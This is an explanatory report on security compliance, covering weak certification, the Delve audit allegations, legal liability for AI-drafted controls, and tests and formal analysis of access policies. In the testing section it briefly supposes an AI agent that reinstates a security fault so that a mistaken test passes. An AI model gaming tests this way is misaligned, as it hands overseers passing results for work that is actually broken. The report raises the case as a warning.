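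The US retailer Target received its payment card certification in September 2013. Between late November and mid-December, criminals stole about 40 million of its customers' card numbers. A US Senate committee's staff reconstructed the attack in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The criminals got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They moved from less sensitive parts of the network to the payment systems, which suggests that Target had not properly separated the two. Target's security software raised alarms, but its staff did not act on them.

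The card industry has often responded to such cases by saying that no breached company was fully compliant at the time of its breach. This may be true, since a company can pass its audit in September and change its network in October. But that makes the certificate much less useful, because a customer can learn only after the theft whether it was still valid.

### The case for certification

Defenders of certification say it sets a minimum standard and doesn't guarantee security. A small company that has no backups, access reviews or plan for a breach will have to create them before an honest auditor passes it. Pawlicki also argues that most companies hire credible accounting firms and that most of those firms use technology properly. She gives no figures, and the AICPA has a stake in certification's reputation, but there is no good evidence that sham audits are the norm.

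There is some evidence that certified organisations suffer fewer incidents. The UK government backs the Cyber Essentials scheme, which covers five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt software updates. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. But organisations that volunteer for a security scheme were probably more careful to begin with, so the scheme may explain only part of the difference.

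Companies that volunteer for certification can also be less trustworthy than average. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dishonest sites gain the most from a seal, so a scheme with lax checks will attract them.

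These results are consistent with each other if strict checking matters more than having a certificate. The Gujarat factories had audits throughout the experiment, but their pollution fell only when auditors had a reason to report the truth.

### The Delve case

Delve is a US start-up that sells compliance software and promises to get customers through audits in days. In March 2026, an anonymous author writing as DeepDelver accused it of faking its customers' compliance. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) claimed to work for a former customer and to have pooled evidence with people at other customers. Much of the evidence came from a spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft audit reports and had become public in December 2025. In an email to customers that DeepDelver reproduced, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, acknowledged that human error had exposed the spreadsheet.

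DeepDelver counted 494 draft SOC 2 reports in the leak. A sentence about security software on employees' computers appeared in 493 of them, and a sentence with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. The claim that the reports were nearly identical is based on these counts, but shared sentences show only that the drafts came from a common template, which companies can reasonably use to describe similar systems.

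The test results are harder to explain. The leak included 259 drafts of Type II reports, in which an auditor has to record the result of each test. According to DeepDelver, all 259 contained the same tests and conclusions. Each recorded that the auditor could not test how the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left during the period. Each also reported no security incidents, in a sentence missing the same word.

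Suppose each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers during the audit period, independently of the others. The chance that all 259 did is 0.95^259, or less than two in a million. Even if each company had a 99% chance, the chance for all 259 would be about 7%. It is much more likely that somebody wrote the conclusion once and the software copied it.

DeepDelver alleged that the drafts contained conclusions before customers had described their company or signed anything. The software had even generated drafts for spreadsheet entries that were evidently tests, with names such as "sdf". However, a draft with a conclusion filled in does not prove that the auditor skipped the work, because an auditor could run the audit tests and then correct the text. To address this, DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports. In the examples shown, the only difference was the auditor's digital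 signature. DeepDelver said the same was true of every other company in the spreadsheet, but a few examples are not enough to support that claim.

The account of DeepDelver's own company describes how the company adopted false policies. Delve's ready-made policies listed safeguards that the company did not have, such as software for managing employees' laptops remotely. Employees took screenshots of their own settings instead. The staff were also able to publish a web page listing the company's security measures before doing any compliance work. If the account is right, the staff knew that the policies were inaccurate but adopted them anyway because rewriting them would have taken a week.

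DeepDelver wrote that quite a few large buyers never looked at the report, while other buyers asked for proof, such as the results of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. DeepDelver's company had never had one, and lost several deals while it tried to catch up.

Delve denies the allegations and said in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it does not issue audit reports. According to Delve, it gives auditors access to the evidence and produces a draft for customers to edit, and then licensed auditors "independently test controls" and issue the final report. Delve said that overlapping language is normal because many companies adopt the same set of controls, and that the auditors provide its templates. It called its ready-made policies and meeting minutes "starting points only", which customers are responsible for correcting. This explains the shared sentences but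 not the 259 identical sets of test results.

Delve's later statements varied in tone. Kaushik, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", and that it was removing some audit firms from its network. In another statement, Delve stood by its work and offered customers free new audits and penetration tests. On April 3, the two founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selective screenshots, according to The Tech (2026), the student newspaper of MIT, where they had studied. By then, the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its programme, though one founder described this as parting ways.

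Some customers made their own checks. The software company Wispr Flow found gaps "between policy and implementation", according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, and another customer hired an independent auditor. These reports support the complaint that the policies were inaccurate, but they do not show who was at fault, because customers were supposed to correct the policies themselves.

No court, regulator or state accountancy board is known to have ruled on the allegations. Neither an investor's decision to drop the company nor the company's decision to drop some auditors is a finding of fraud. Customers that relied on flawed reports may face legal exposure themselves, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out.

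The case is also poor evidence about language models, because the allegations concern weak auditing. DeepDelver described the product as "practically devoid of any real AI", and a template with blanks for the customer's name does not require AI.

Delve's software could use a model to answer the security questionnaires that buyers send, and DeepDelver's company used it for about 70% of the questions on one. The software relied on the adopted policies and falsely answered that the company managed its laptops remotely, had undergone a 200-hour penetration test and regularly practised restoring its backups. It had apparently summarised its sources correctly, but the sources were false, so retrieval would not have prevented the errors.

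### How the AICPA responded

Accountants had raised the problem before DeepDelver's post. In February 2026, Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports were plainly templates, and that any five of them would be identical except for the client's logo. According to the article, the AICPA was exploring a "SOC Quality Center", which could give participating firms a mark of quality.

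The AICPA then published more detailed guidance on auditors' independence in *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026). Under this guidance, auditors should identify anything in a deal with a software vendor that threatens their independence and add safeguards. If the safeguards are not enough, auditors should refuse the work or end the deal. The guidance applies existing ethics rules to these deals and creates no new rules.

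The most practical change is to peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm check the quality of its work. In May 2026, the AICPA alerted reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm finishes audits unreasonably fast or shows other warning signs, reviewers may compare several files, often about five, to look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures.

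An audit counts as "nonconforming", meaning that it fails to meet professional standards in an important way, if the firm has not adapted it to the client's risks. The firm is then more likely to receive a poor review and to have to change its procedures or let an outsider check its completed work. The AICPA also planned to contact review teams, starting on June 1, before they examined firms with SOC 2 clients. A separate programme already sends experts to check some of the reviewers' conclusions.

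Comparing several reports is a sensible way to detect copying, because a copied report can look fine by itself. But peer reviewers examine the auditor's files, not the client's systems, so they could miss a well-documented test of the wrong thing. Peer review also covers only enrolled firms. According to Pawlicki, people who sign fraudulent reports without a licence or peer review are breaking state law, and the states are responsible for stopping them.

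The AICPA's published warnings did not name Delve and are not a finding against it, but they show that the AICPA considers templated audits a problem that extends beyond one vendor.

### Are documents losing their value as evidence?

A written policy used to be weak evidence of effort even when nobody checked it. Somebody had to learn how the hospital assigns nurses to describe it in detail, and a hospital that had gone to that trouble had probably thought about enforcing the policy. Economists call this a costly signal. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence showed that employers can learn something about a worker from a qualification that teaches nothing, as long as it is harder for less able people to obtain. If it becomes equally easy for everyone to obtain, employers learn nothing from it.

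Language models make security documents quick to draft, as Ling and colleagues' study at AWS illustrates. A company that has never thought about access control can now produce a policy as detailed as one from a company that has spent months on it. An auditor or customer who receives both may no longer be able to tell them apart by the quality of the writing.

One objection is that security documents were cheap long before language models. Companies could buy packs of policies and fill in their name, and DeepDelver alleged that Delve's customers were doing roughly that. Experienced readers could already ignore polished boilerplate.

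But that reader could recognise boilerplate because it was generic. The February article in the Journal of Accountancy advises buyers to ask whether a report seems tailored to the system it describes, and the AICPA's peer reviewers look for identical text. DeepDelver found the pattern in Delve's drafts by searching for repeated sentences. A language model could have written each of the 494 descriptions differently, named the right cloud provider in each and removed the grammatical mistakes. These checks would then have found less, even if the audit work were equally poor. Models therefore weaken tailoring as evidence of sound audit work more than they weaken documents in general.

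Nobody appears to have measured this for security policies or audit reports. The closest measurement comes from job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) scored how closely freelancers on Freelancer.com tailored their proposals to each job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored proposals before language models became available, but not afterwards.

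Galdin and Silbert also modeled the market to estimate what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In their simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often than in the market before language models, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Both percentages depend on the model's assumptions.

Security buyers have some protections that employers on Freelancer.com lack. They can ask for an export of the live settings, request a demonstration or hire someone to attack the system, and some of DeepDelver's customers did ask for proof. A language model can also help a buyer get through a long report that would otherwise go unread, so the technology that makes reports easier to write could also make them easier to check. But an employer soon finds out if a freelancer can't do the job, while a hospital may not discover for years that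 its supplier's access controls did not exist.

Researchers could measure the effect by collecting security policies written before and after 2022, scoring how specific each one is, and testing whether the companies' systems did what the policies described. If specific policies once predicted working controls but no longer do, auditors should give specificity less weight. Such a study would need access to many companies' live systems, which may be why nobody has published one.

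## Who answers for a wrong control that a model drafted?

The organisation that adopts a control answers for it, whether a person or a model wrote the draft. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied this principle to AI-written documents in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated April 2 to a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs.

### A drug maker that relied on AI agents

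When FDA investigators inspected Purolea's factory in October 2025, the company told them it used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its product specifications, its procedures and its master production records, which set out how to make each product.

The investigators found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without process validation, which federal rules require. Process validation means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The company replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent, in the FDA's words, "never told you it was required".

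This was an omission error. The company missed validation because the agent did not mention it. Nothing in the letter suggests that the agent gave a wrong answer about validation, and perhaps nobody asked. Someone at Purolea could have read every document the agents wrote, found each one accurate, and still not learned that a step was missing.

The FDA based its objection on a rule that long predates language models. That rule, 21 CFR 211.22(c), makes a drug company's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting the procedures and specifications that affect its products. The FDA accepts that a company may use AI to help write these documents, but the company must check that they are accurate and meet the manufacturing rules. The FDA told Purolea that its failure to check them violated 211.22(c). The missing validation violated a separate rule, 21 CFR 211.100.

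Purolea had already stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for this work, someone with authority in its quality unit must review and clear whatever the agent produces, including its recommendations. This review might not catch another omission, because a reviewer who has never heard of process validation won't notice that it's missing. The FDA also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit its entire operation, which is probably the better remedy for this kind of error.

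The case concerns drug manufacturing, not cybersecurity, and Purolea had many other failings. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the factory. The company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes, and it sold unapproved drugs for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA would very likely have sent a warning letter even if a person had written every document. A warning letter states the agency's position and is not a court ruling.

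Purolea also accepted its suppliers' certificates for ingredients without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. A hospital makes much the same mistake when it files a vendor's SOC 2 security audit report without reading it.

### Deloitte's refund

The best-known refund for AI errors in a professional report also involved compliance work. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte to review a compliance framework and its IT system, which automatically penalise jobseekers on welfare. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* calls this an "independent assurance review", so it resembled an audit.

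Deloitte's 237-page report, published in July 2025, found widespread problems with the system. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic papers that did not exist and quoted words that a federal court had never written. Deloitte issued a corrected version and agreed to refund part of its fee of 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000), Newsday (2025) reported. In the new version, the firm disclosed that it had used a language model through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

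Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's "substantive content, findings, and recommendations", according to Fortune (2025). This may be true, since models in Mariyanayagam's tests often gave sensible advice while citing the wrong clause. But a client pays for an independent review so that it does not have to repeat the work, and invented references make it impossible to trace the reasoning back to its sources. Neither the firm's checks nor the department's caught the errors, which an outsider spotted after the department had published the report.

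In November 2025, Fortune reported that a second Deloitte report contained fabricated research. A Canadian government had paid more than a million dollars for the report, and nobody had announced a refund at that point.

The AI suppliers played no visible part in these cases. The FDA addressed its letter to Purolea's owner and blacked out what appears to be the name of the AI product. Deloitte paid the Australian refund itself. Delve also limited its own role, leaving customers to correct its ready-made policies.

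### No confirmed case in cybersecurity

No public case appears to trace a failed security control to a language model's draft. There also seems to be no confirmed case of a company citing non-existent rules in an AI-written answer to a regulator, although judges have sanctioned many lawyers for citing court decisions that a model invented. DeepDelver's account of Delve's questionnaire tool comes closest, but it is an allegation, and the tool apparently repeated false policies rather than inventing anything.

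This absence of reported cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Lawyers get caught because their opponents look up the cases they cite, but few people look up the clauses cited in a company's access policy. A company that discovers a wrong control can usually fix it without telling anyone.

Enforcement is also slow. In one of the cases below, a research organisation submitted an allegedly false security score in December 2020 and settled in September 2025. At that pace, a case about a document a model drafted in 2026 might not become public until about 2031.

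### How fraud law reaches false security claims

The US government already penalises contractors for claiming security they do not have, mainly under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. The falsehood must also be material, which roughly means that it could influence the decision to pay. The Justice Department has used the law against contractors with poor cybersecurity since 2022, according to *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026).

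In November 2026, Johnson Controls, which supplies heating, cooling and other building systems, and two of its subsidiaries agreed to pay a $5 million settlement. Their contracts with NASA and three federal departments required them to apply specified security controls. According to WSB-TV's report on the Justice Department's announcement, *$5 million settlement reached after company allegedly failed to protect sensitive government data* (2026), prosecutors alleged that the company failed to control access to protected information between January 2018 and August 2025. They also alleged that it had no compliant system security plan, the document that describes a system's controls, and that it failed to document or carry out plans to fix its weaknesses.

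Other organisations have settled similar allegations. They include ILC, which makes defence and aerospace equipment; the Navy contractor LOGZONE (Justice Department, *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act Liability*); and an affiliate of the Georgia Institute of Technology (Justice Department, *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*).

| Organisation | Payment | Main allegations | Who raised the problem |
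|---|---|---|---|
| ILC (November 2026) | $13 million | Stored sensitive data in an outside company's cloud without proper safeguards; lacked up-to-date security plans | Its former director of cybersecurity |
| Johnson Controls (November 2026) | $5 million | Poor access control; deficient security plan | Two former employees |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation (September 2025) | $875,000 | No antivirus software in a lab that did defence research; false security score | Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team |
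| LOGZONE (June 2026) | $507,144 | Did not implement important controls | Government assessors |

All four cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. AI drafting does not appear in the published accounts, and much of the alleged conduct predates ChatGPT. The cases are still relevant because liability depends on whether the claim was true and what the company knew, regardless of who wrote it.

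The Georgia Tech case is the closest to a control that exists only on paper. Defence contractors score themselves against NIST SP 800-171, a set of 110 security requirements for protecting sensitive government information held outside government. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it has not met. Georgia Tech reported a score of 98 for its whole campus. The government alleged that the campus had no single IT system to score, and that the score was for a "fictitious" environment rather than any system that would hold defence information.

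A language model could easily write a detailed security plan for a system that does not exist, and comparing the plan with the score might reveal nothing wrong. In LOGZONE's case, government assessors checked whether the company had implemented the controls and gave it a score of −170.

In the other three cases, the allegations came from former staff. The law encourages this by letting people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. ILC's former cybersecurity director will receive $2.35 million (18% of the settlement), one of the Johnson Controls employees $850,000 (17%), and the two from Georgia Tech shared $201,250 (23%). An engineer who knows that a model-written plan describes controls that don't exist would therefore have a financial reason to report it, particularly if managers had ignored a warning.

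A buyer can also inherit liability. Ingersoll Rand acquired ILC Dover in June 2024 and said ILC Dover met the requirements by that October, but the claims about earlier years remained. In another case, a company that bought a contractor's cybersecurity business became the "successor in liability", and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advises buyers to check for such liability before a purchase. As more companies use models to draft their security plans, buyers will also need to find out whether anyone checked the plans.

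### When an unchecked draft could become fraud

Under the Act, "knowingly" covers actual knowledge that a claim is false, deliberate ignorance of whether it is true, and reckless disregard for whether it is true. The government does not have to prove intent to defraud. Zuckerman Law's *Scienter Under the False Claims Act Does Not Require Proof of Specific Intent* notes that an honest mistake in a contract ordinarily does not meet this standard.

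Suppose a company hosts medical records for a military hospital. A model drafts the company's security plan, which states that employees lose access on the day they leave. Removing access actually takes three weeks, because the personnel department sends its list of leavers once a month. The company submits the plan and gets paid.

If an engineer had checked the plan against the live system but misread a setting, the company could reasonably call the error an honest mistake. If the engineer had reported the three-week delay and a manager submitted the plan anyway, the company would have known the plan was false. The case is harder to judge if nobody read the model's text before the company submitted it.

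No court appears to have decided whether that would be reckless. A prosecutor could argue that everyone in the field knows models invent things, citing surveys such as Ethisphere's. The company might reply that its model was usually right, and this defence will become more plausible as models improve. But even a model that never misquotes a standard has no information about when an employee's access ends unless someone supplies it, so the company would be making a claim about its own system without having checked it.

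A dated record of who compared the plan with the system, and what they found, would help show that an error was honest. A signature from someone who never made that comparison could suggest that the error was dishonest, because the signature would be a second false statement.

The False Claims Act covers only claims for government money. The Federal Trade Commission treats false security promises to consumers as a deceptive practice and may take action against companies that make them. Business customers can sue for breach of contract or, like the Australian government, negotiate a refund.

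### Binding duties and official advice

Few rules specifically require a person to check a security control that a model drafted. Most official documents about AI and human review are advice or apply to different work. The FDA's demand applies to drug makers, so a company in another industry has to look at its own regulations and contracts, and at the general law on false statements.

NIST's advice is voluntary for most companies. It published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The supplement lists invented content and over-reliance among the risks, and suggests that organisations verify the sources and citations in a model's output. But a contract can make NIST's advice mandatory. Companies like LOGZONE had to follow another NIST publication, SP 800-171, because the Defense Department has written it into contracts since 2017. A hospital could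 similarly require its suppliers to have a named person check any AI-drafted control.

Auditors' duties come mostly from general auditing standards. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets binding standards for audits of listed companies and of brokers and dealers. These standards make the partner in charge responsible for the audit and for supervising the people who work on it. An auditor who lets a model draft a finding is therefore still responsible for having evidence to support it. In July 2024, PCAOB staff published a note on how audit firms said they were using generative AI, but it created no new requirements.

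In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits. It explains how auditors might document their use of an AI tool and includes a worked example, but it does not add to the binding auditing standards. In a review published at the same time, the regulator found that the six largest firms were not formally monitoring how their automated tools affected audit quality.

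Both regulators deal with audits of financial statements, so their documents do not directly govern a SOC 2 report. An accountant who writes one must follow the AICPA's professional standards, which also require evidence and supervision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but it probably doesn't cover most drafting of security controls. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers have to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. A separate article requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Safety components of critical infrastructure also count as high-risk, but the Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A general chatbot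 that writes a hospital's access policy would normally fall outside these categories.

The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, including those in Article 14. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A company that sells a high-risk system needs to follow these dates, but a hospital that uses a model to draft its nurse policy has more pressing obligations, because data protection law already requires it to keep patients' records secure, whoever wrote the policy.

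## Which errors can tests and formal analysis catch?

Automated checks reliably catch code that is malformed or refers to things that do not exist. They catch a rule that grants too much access only if somebody tests a request that the rule wrongly allows or states what the rule must never allow. The table shows how seven kinds of check, from the simplest to the most thorough, handle the faulty nurse rule, which lets any nurse read any patient's record.

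| Check | A mistake it catches | Does it catch the faulty nurse rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | A missing bracket | No |
| Linting | Untidy or suspicious code | No |
| Fixed vocabulary | A misspelled field name | No |
| Benchmark scanner | A database open to the internet | No |
| Positive test | A rule that locks out an assigned nurse | No |
| Negative test | A forbidden request that gets through | Only if the request comes from an unassigned nurse |
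| Formal analysis | Any request that breaks a stated property | Only if the property mentions assignment |

### Checks that read the code

A compiler checks that code is well formed, and a linter looks for poor style and suspicious patterns in code that compiles. *RegoMender* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents that repairs faulty policies, includes both in the usual workflow for Rego, along with tests and compliance checks. The nurse rule is valid, tidy Rego, so it passes the compiler and the linter.

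Checking policies against a fixed vocabulary catches more errors. In Cedar, an engineer can write a schema that lists the application's types of user, resource and action, and the fields each one has. A program called a validator then rejects any policy that uses a name outside the schema. This check matters because Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error while running (Disselkoen, Eline et al., *How We Built Cedar*, 2024). Misspelling `assignedNurses` in a `permit` rule keeps everyone out, and the staff soon complain, but misspelling `relatives` in a `forbid` rule silently removes the prohibition, so a nurse can read her brother's record.

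The faulty nurse rule passes the validator because every name in it is real. *SOCpilot* (2026), a system that checks models' plans for responding to security incidents, has a similar gap. It discards any action outside an approved catalogue, but an approved action that doesn't suit the incident can stay in the plan.

Scanners such as Checkov compare settings with a list of known bad patterns. Those lists don't include one hospital's ward assignments, so a scanner would find nothing wrong with the nurse rule. Scanners can also misjudge patterns they know. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies for a message queue on Amazon's cloud. The first lets anyone send messages, but only from a particular source. The second adds the prefix `ForAllValues` to the condition, which changes its meaning to "if the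 request names a source, it must be this one". A request that names no source is allowed, so anyone can send messages to the queue.

A scanner that flags every policy containing "anyone" would raise a false alarm about the first policy, while one that accepts "anyone" whenever the policy has a condition would miss the security hole in the second. Existing third-party tools are prone to both errors, according to *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning*, a paper from Amazon.

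### Three tests of the nurse rule

Suppose Ana is the nurse assigned to a patient, Ben is a nurse on another ward and Carl is a clerk. Each of them tries to read the patient's record.

| Request from | Correct answer | Faulty rule's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, assigned nurse | Allow | Allow |
| Carl, clerk | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ben, nurse on another ward | Refuse | Allow |

A team that tested only Ana and Carl would see every test pass. In Rego, the missing test looks like this:

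```
test_unassigned_nurse_refused if {
    not allow with input as {
        "user": {"id": "ben", "role": "nurse"},
        "action": "read",
        "resource": {
            "type": "patient_record",
            "assigned_nurses": ["ana"]
        }
    }
}
```

Ben's request is a good test because it breaks only one of the correct rule's four conditions. Carl's request breaks two, since he is neither a nurse nor on the list. If an engineer deleted the line that checks for the nurse role, the assignment line would still keep Carl out and his test would still pass. A better version would put Carl on the list and check that the system still refuses him. The nurse rule needs four such negative tests, one for each condition.

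Models often write the tests as well as the policy. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) describes a system that extracts the parts of a written requirement and generates both the Rego code and its tests from those parts, much as Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's pipeline does. A single misreading of the requirement can put the same error in both the code and the tests.

The same misreading can also produce a test that passes only if the fault is present. A model that takes the policy to cover all nurses might write a test that Ben *can* open the record. When an engineer later corrects the rule, that test will fail, and an AI agent told to make every test pass may put the fault back. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which introduces formal analysis for the company's rule language CEL, warns that an agent that fits its policy too closely to existing tests "may fail spectacularly in production".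 A person who writes the tests without seeing the code, and asks the ward manager which staff must be kept out, is less likely to repeat the model's mistake.

### How formal analysis works

Formal analysis covers every possible request at once by treating the policy as a logical formula. The formula is true for exactly those requests that the policy allows. For a user *u*, an action *a* and a resource *r*, the faulty nurse rule becomes:

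```
allowed = nurse(u) AND a = read AND record(r)
```

In a larger policy, a request is allowed if at least one allow rule matches it and no deny rule does.

Someone then has to state a property that the policy must satisfy. Here, no nurse may read the record of a patient who is not assigned to that nurse. A request violates the property if:

```
violation = nurse(u) AND a = read AND record(r)
            AND NOT (u in assigned(r))
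```

The analysis asks a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, whether any request fits both descriptions:

```
Is there any u, a, r such that: allowed AND violation ?
```

For the faulty rule there is, and the solver returns an example:

```
u = Ben, a nurse
a = read
r = record 17, assigned nurses: Ana
```

This counterexample is the request that the team forgot to test. The correct rule adds `u in assigned(r)` to the first formula. This condition contradicts the last line of the second formula, so no request can satisfy both, and the solver finds the query unsatisfiable. This proves that the rule never breaks the property for any nurse or record, including ones that don't exist yet. The solver uses logical deduction instead of trying requests one by one.

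Amazon designed Cedar so that software can determine whether two versions of a policy allow the same requests. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) tested this by rewriting the policies of three example applications and comparing the new versions with the originals. Translating and solving each question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. Rego is more flexible, which makes it harder to analyse. It is based on Datalog, and no program can always determine whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. A hospital that uses Rego may therefore have to rely more on tests.

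Comparing two versions of a policy can reveal errors even when nobody has written down a property to check. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announces a free toolkit for such comparisons, gives the example of a photo-sharing service whose policy lets people see all their own photos and anyone else's public ones. An engineer splits the policy into three simpler rules, one of which forbids access to private files. Because `forbid` overrides `permit`, people can no longer see their own private photos, and the toolkit reports that the new policy is "less permissive" than the old one. It would report the faulty nurse rule as more permissive than the correct one.

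### Formal analysis at Amazon

Amazon has for years used a tool called Zelkova to run this kind of analysis on its customers' cloud policies. Backes and colleagues illustrate it with a policy that lets everyone read a university course's folder, except that students may not read the exam answers. A lecturer who tested this policy with a student's account would see the system refuse the request. But the exception covers only students, so a stranger can read the answers.

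To catch this, the university can write a second policy that sets an upper limit on access, for example by allowing downloads only from its own network. Zelkova then checks whether the real policy allows anything that the limit does not. It returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or the policy contains something it cannot handle. In a sample of one million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. By 2018, Amazon's services were calling it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day.

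Many customers could not say precisely what they wanted Zelkova to check, so Amazon launched IAM Access Analyzer in December 2019. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, 2020) describes the tool, which reports who has access, in a list of short findings, rather than whether a policy is correct. In one example, three interacting rules become three findings: requests from network A, requests from organisation 2, and requests from network B if they also come from organisation 1. The findings can be slightly too broad, but together they cover every request that the policy allows.

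The researchers tested the method on 165 of the more complex policies in a random sample of 1,387 in use. It took less than 430 milliseconds per finding for all but one policy. A summary of the faulty nurse rule in this style would be "any nurse can read any record", and a ward manager could see the problem without knowing Cedar.

### Can a model replace the solver?

A language model can also read a policy and predict what it allows, but the models that Vatsa and colleagues tested did this badly. For each of 587 policies, the researchers gave the models 20 requests, half of which the policy should allow. The reasoning models predicted 59.1% to 67.9% of the outcomes correctly, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

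Most of the same models did much better at rebuilding a policy from their own explanation of it. Among the reasoning models, Claude scored lowest, and the others all succeeded at least 86.4% of the time. Models that do not reason step by step succeeded 15.4% to 45.8% of the time. Grok 3 performed best, but it is now old, and current models would probably do better. The policies were also less varied than their number suggests, because the dataset consists of 41 policies from user forums and automatically altered versions of them.

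Vatsa and colleagues describe two subtle ways a model's policy can grant more access than requested. When asked to let developers read project files, a model might grant access to everything whose name starts with `project-` instead of only the folder `project-data/`. When asked to cover storage for logs and backups, it might include any folder whose name contains "log" or "backup", such as `blog-drafts`. A test that used only the intended folders would miss both errors.

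One remedy combines a language model with formal analysis. A conventional program works out exactly which resources a policy allows and writes them as a pattern, which can run to thousands of characters. The model shortens the pattern, and the program measures how closely the short version matches the exact one. If the match falls below the user's chosen threshold, the user gets the exact version instead. The model's version matched perfectly for 497 of 546 policies, but for 27 it had almost nothing in common with the exact pattern and, without the check, would have looked just as trustworthy.

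Vatsa and colleagues tested the summaries with 41 software engineers and graduate students, who compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. Only 16 correctly saw that the new version had removed no access when they read the raw policies, compared with 38 when they used the tool. Everyone did the task without the tool first, so much of the improvement may have come from practice, although the researchers estimate that practice could not explain all of it.

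### Letting a model fill in the blanks

A model cannot drop a condition from code that it does not write. In Cedar, an engineer can write the nurse rule once as a template, with the assignment condition fixed and a blank for the staff group. A model could fill the blank with "nurses" or "physiotherapists" but could not remove the condition, although it could still choose the wrong group.

*ACE* (Ceesay, Sahay and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to Suricata, a program that watches network traffic for attacks. When Suricata raises an alert, GPT-4.1 describes the threat and ranks the SP 800-53 controls that seem relevant. An ordinary program then writes a new detection rule by inserting a detail, such as a web address, into a fixed template. It takes that detail from the original alert, not from the model's description.

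The researchers simulated eight attacks in a laboratory with two virtual machines. ACE wrote six rules, all based on three of the attacks, because the other alerts had no suitable detail to put in a template. It installed all six, and three samples of normal traffic set off no new alerts.

These results show that templates can produce valid rules, but not that the rules were useful. Ceesay and colleagues confirmed installation by checking that the rules appeared in the right file, but did not report whether the rules caught a repeat of the attack. One rule relied only on the attacker's internet address, which an attacker can fake or share with innocent users. The model reported its own confidence in the matches to SP 800-53, so the average of 0.87 does not measure accuracy.

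### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property someone stated. If the hospital states only that clerks may not read records, the faulty nurse rule will pass. If it states that no nurse may ever read an unassigned patient's record, the solver will report the emergency override as a violation. Even a word like "public" needs a definition. In *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024), a policy can count as public if it allows access from more than a set number of internet addresses.

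Vatsa and colleagues see a paradox here. If an administrator can specify a policy completely, a conventional program can produce the code without a language model, but if the specification is ambiguous, there is no definite standard for checking the model's work. However, a useful property can be much shorter than a full specification. The hospital's policy might need dozens of rules for doctors, pharmacists and emergencies, but one sentence about nurses is enough to expose the missing condition. A person should write or at least check that sentence, because a model that misread the requirement could leave "assigned" out of the property too.

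The formula also has to match the system that makes the real decisions. On Amazon's cloud, several policies can apply to one request. Suppose a company's storage policy gives a partner company access without naming individual staff, and the partner then passes that access to one employee. Amazon's system allows the employee's request, but an analysis of the storage policy alone would conclude that it is refused. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of how the policies combine, which matched the real system in all of the roughly 1,500 cases compared.

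The comparison also found two situations that Amazon's documentation did not describe correctly, and Amazon has since changed the documentation. Anyone who built a model from the earlier version, or used retrieval to give it to a language model, could have repeated those mistakes. The combined analysis now handles about two million requests a week inside Amazon. In a sample of one million requests, it answered 99% within 349 milliseconds.

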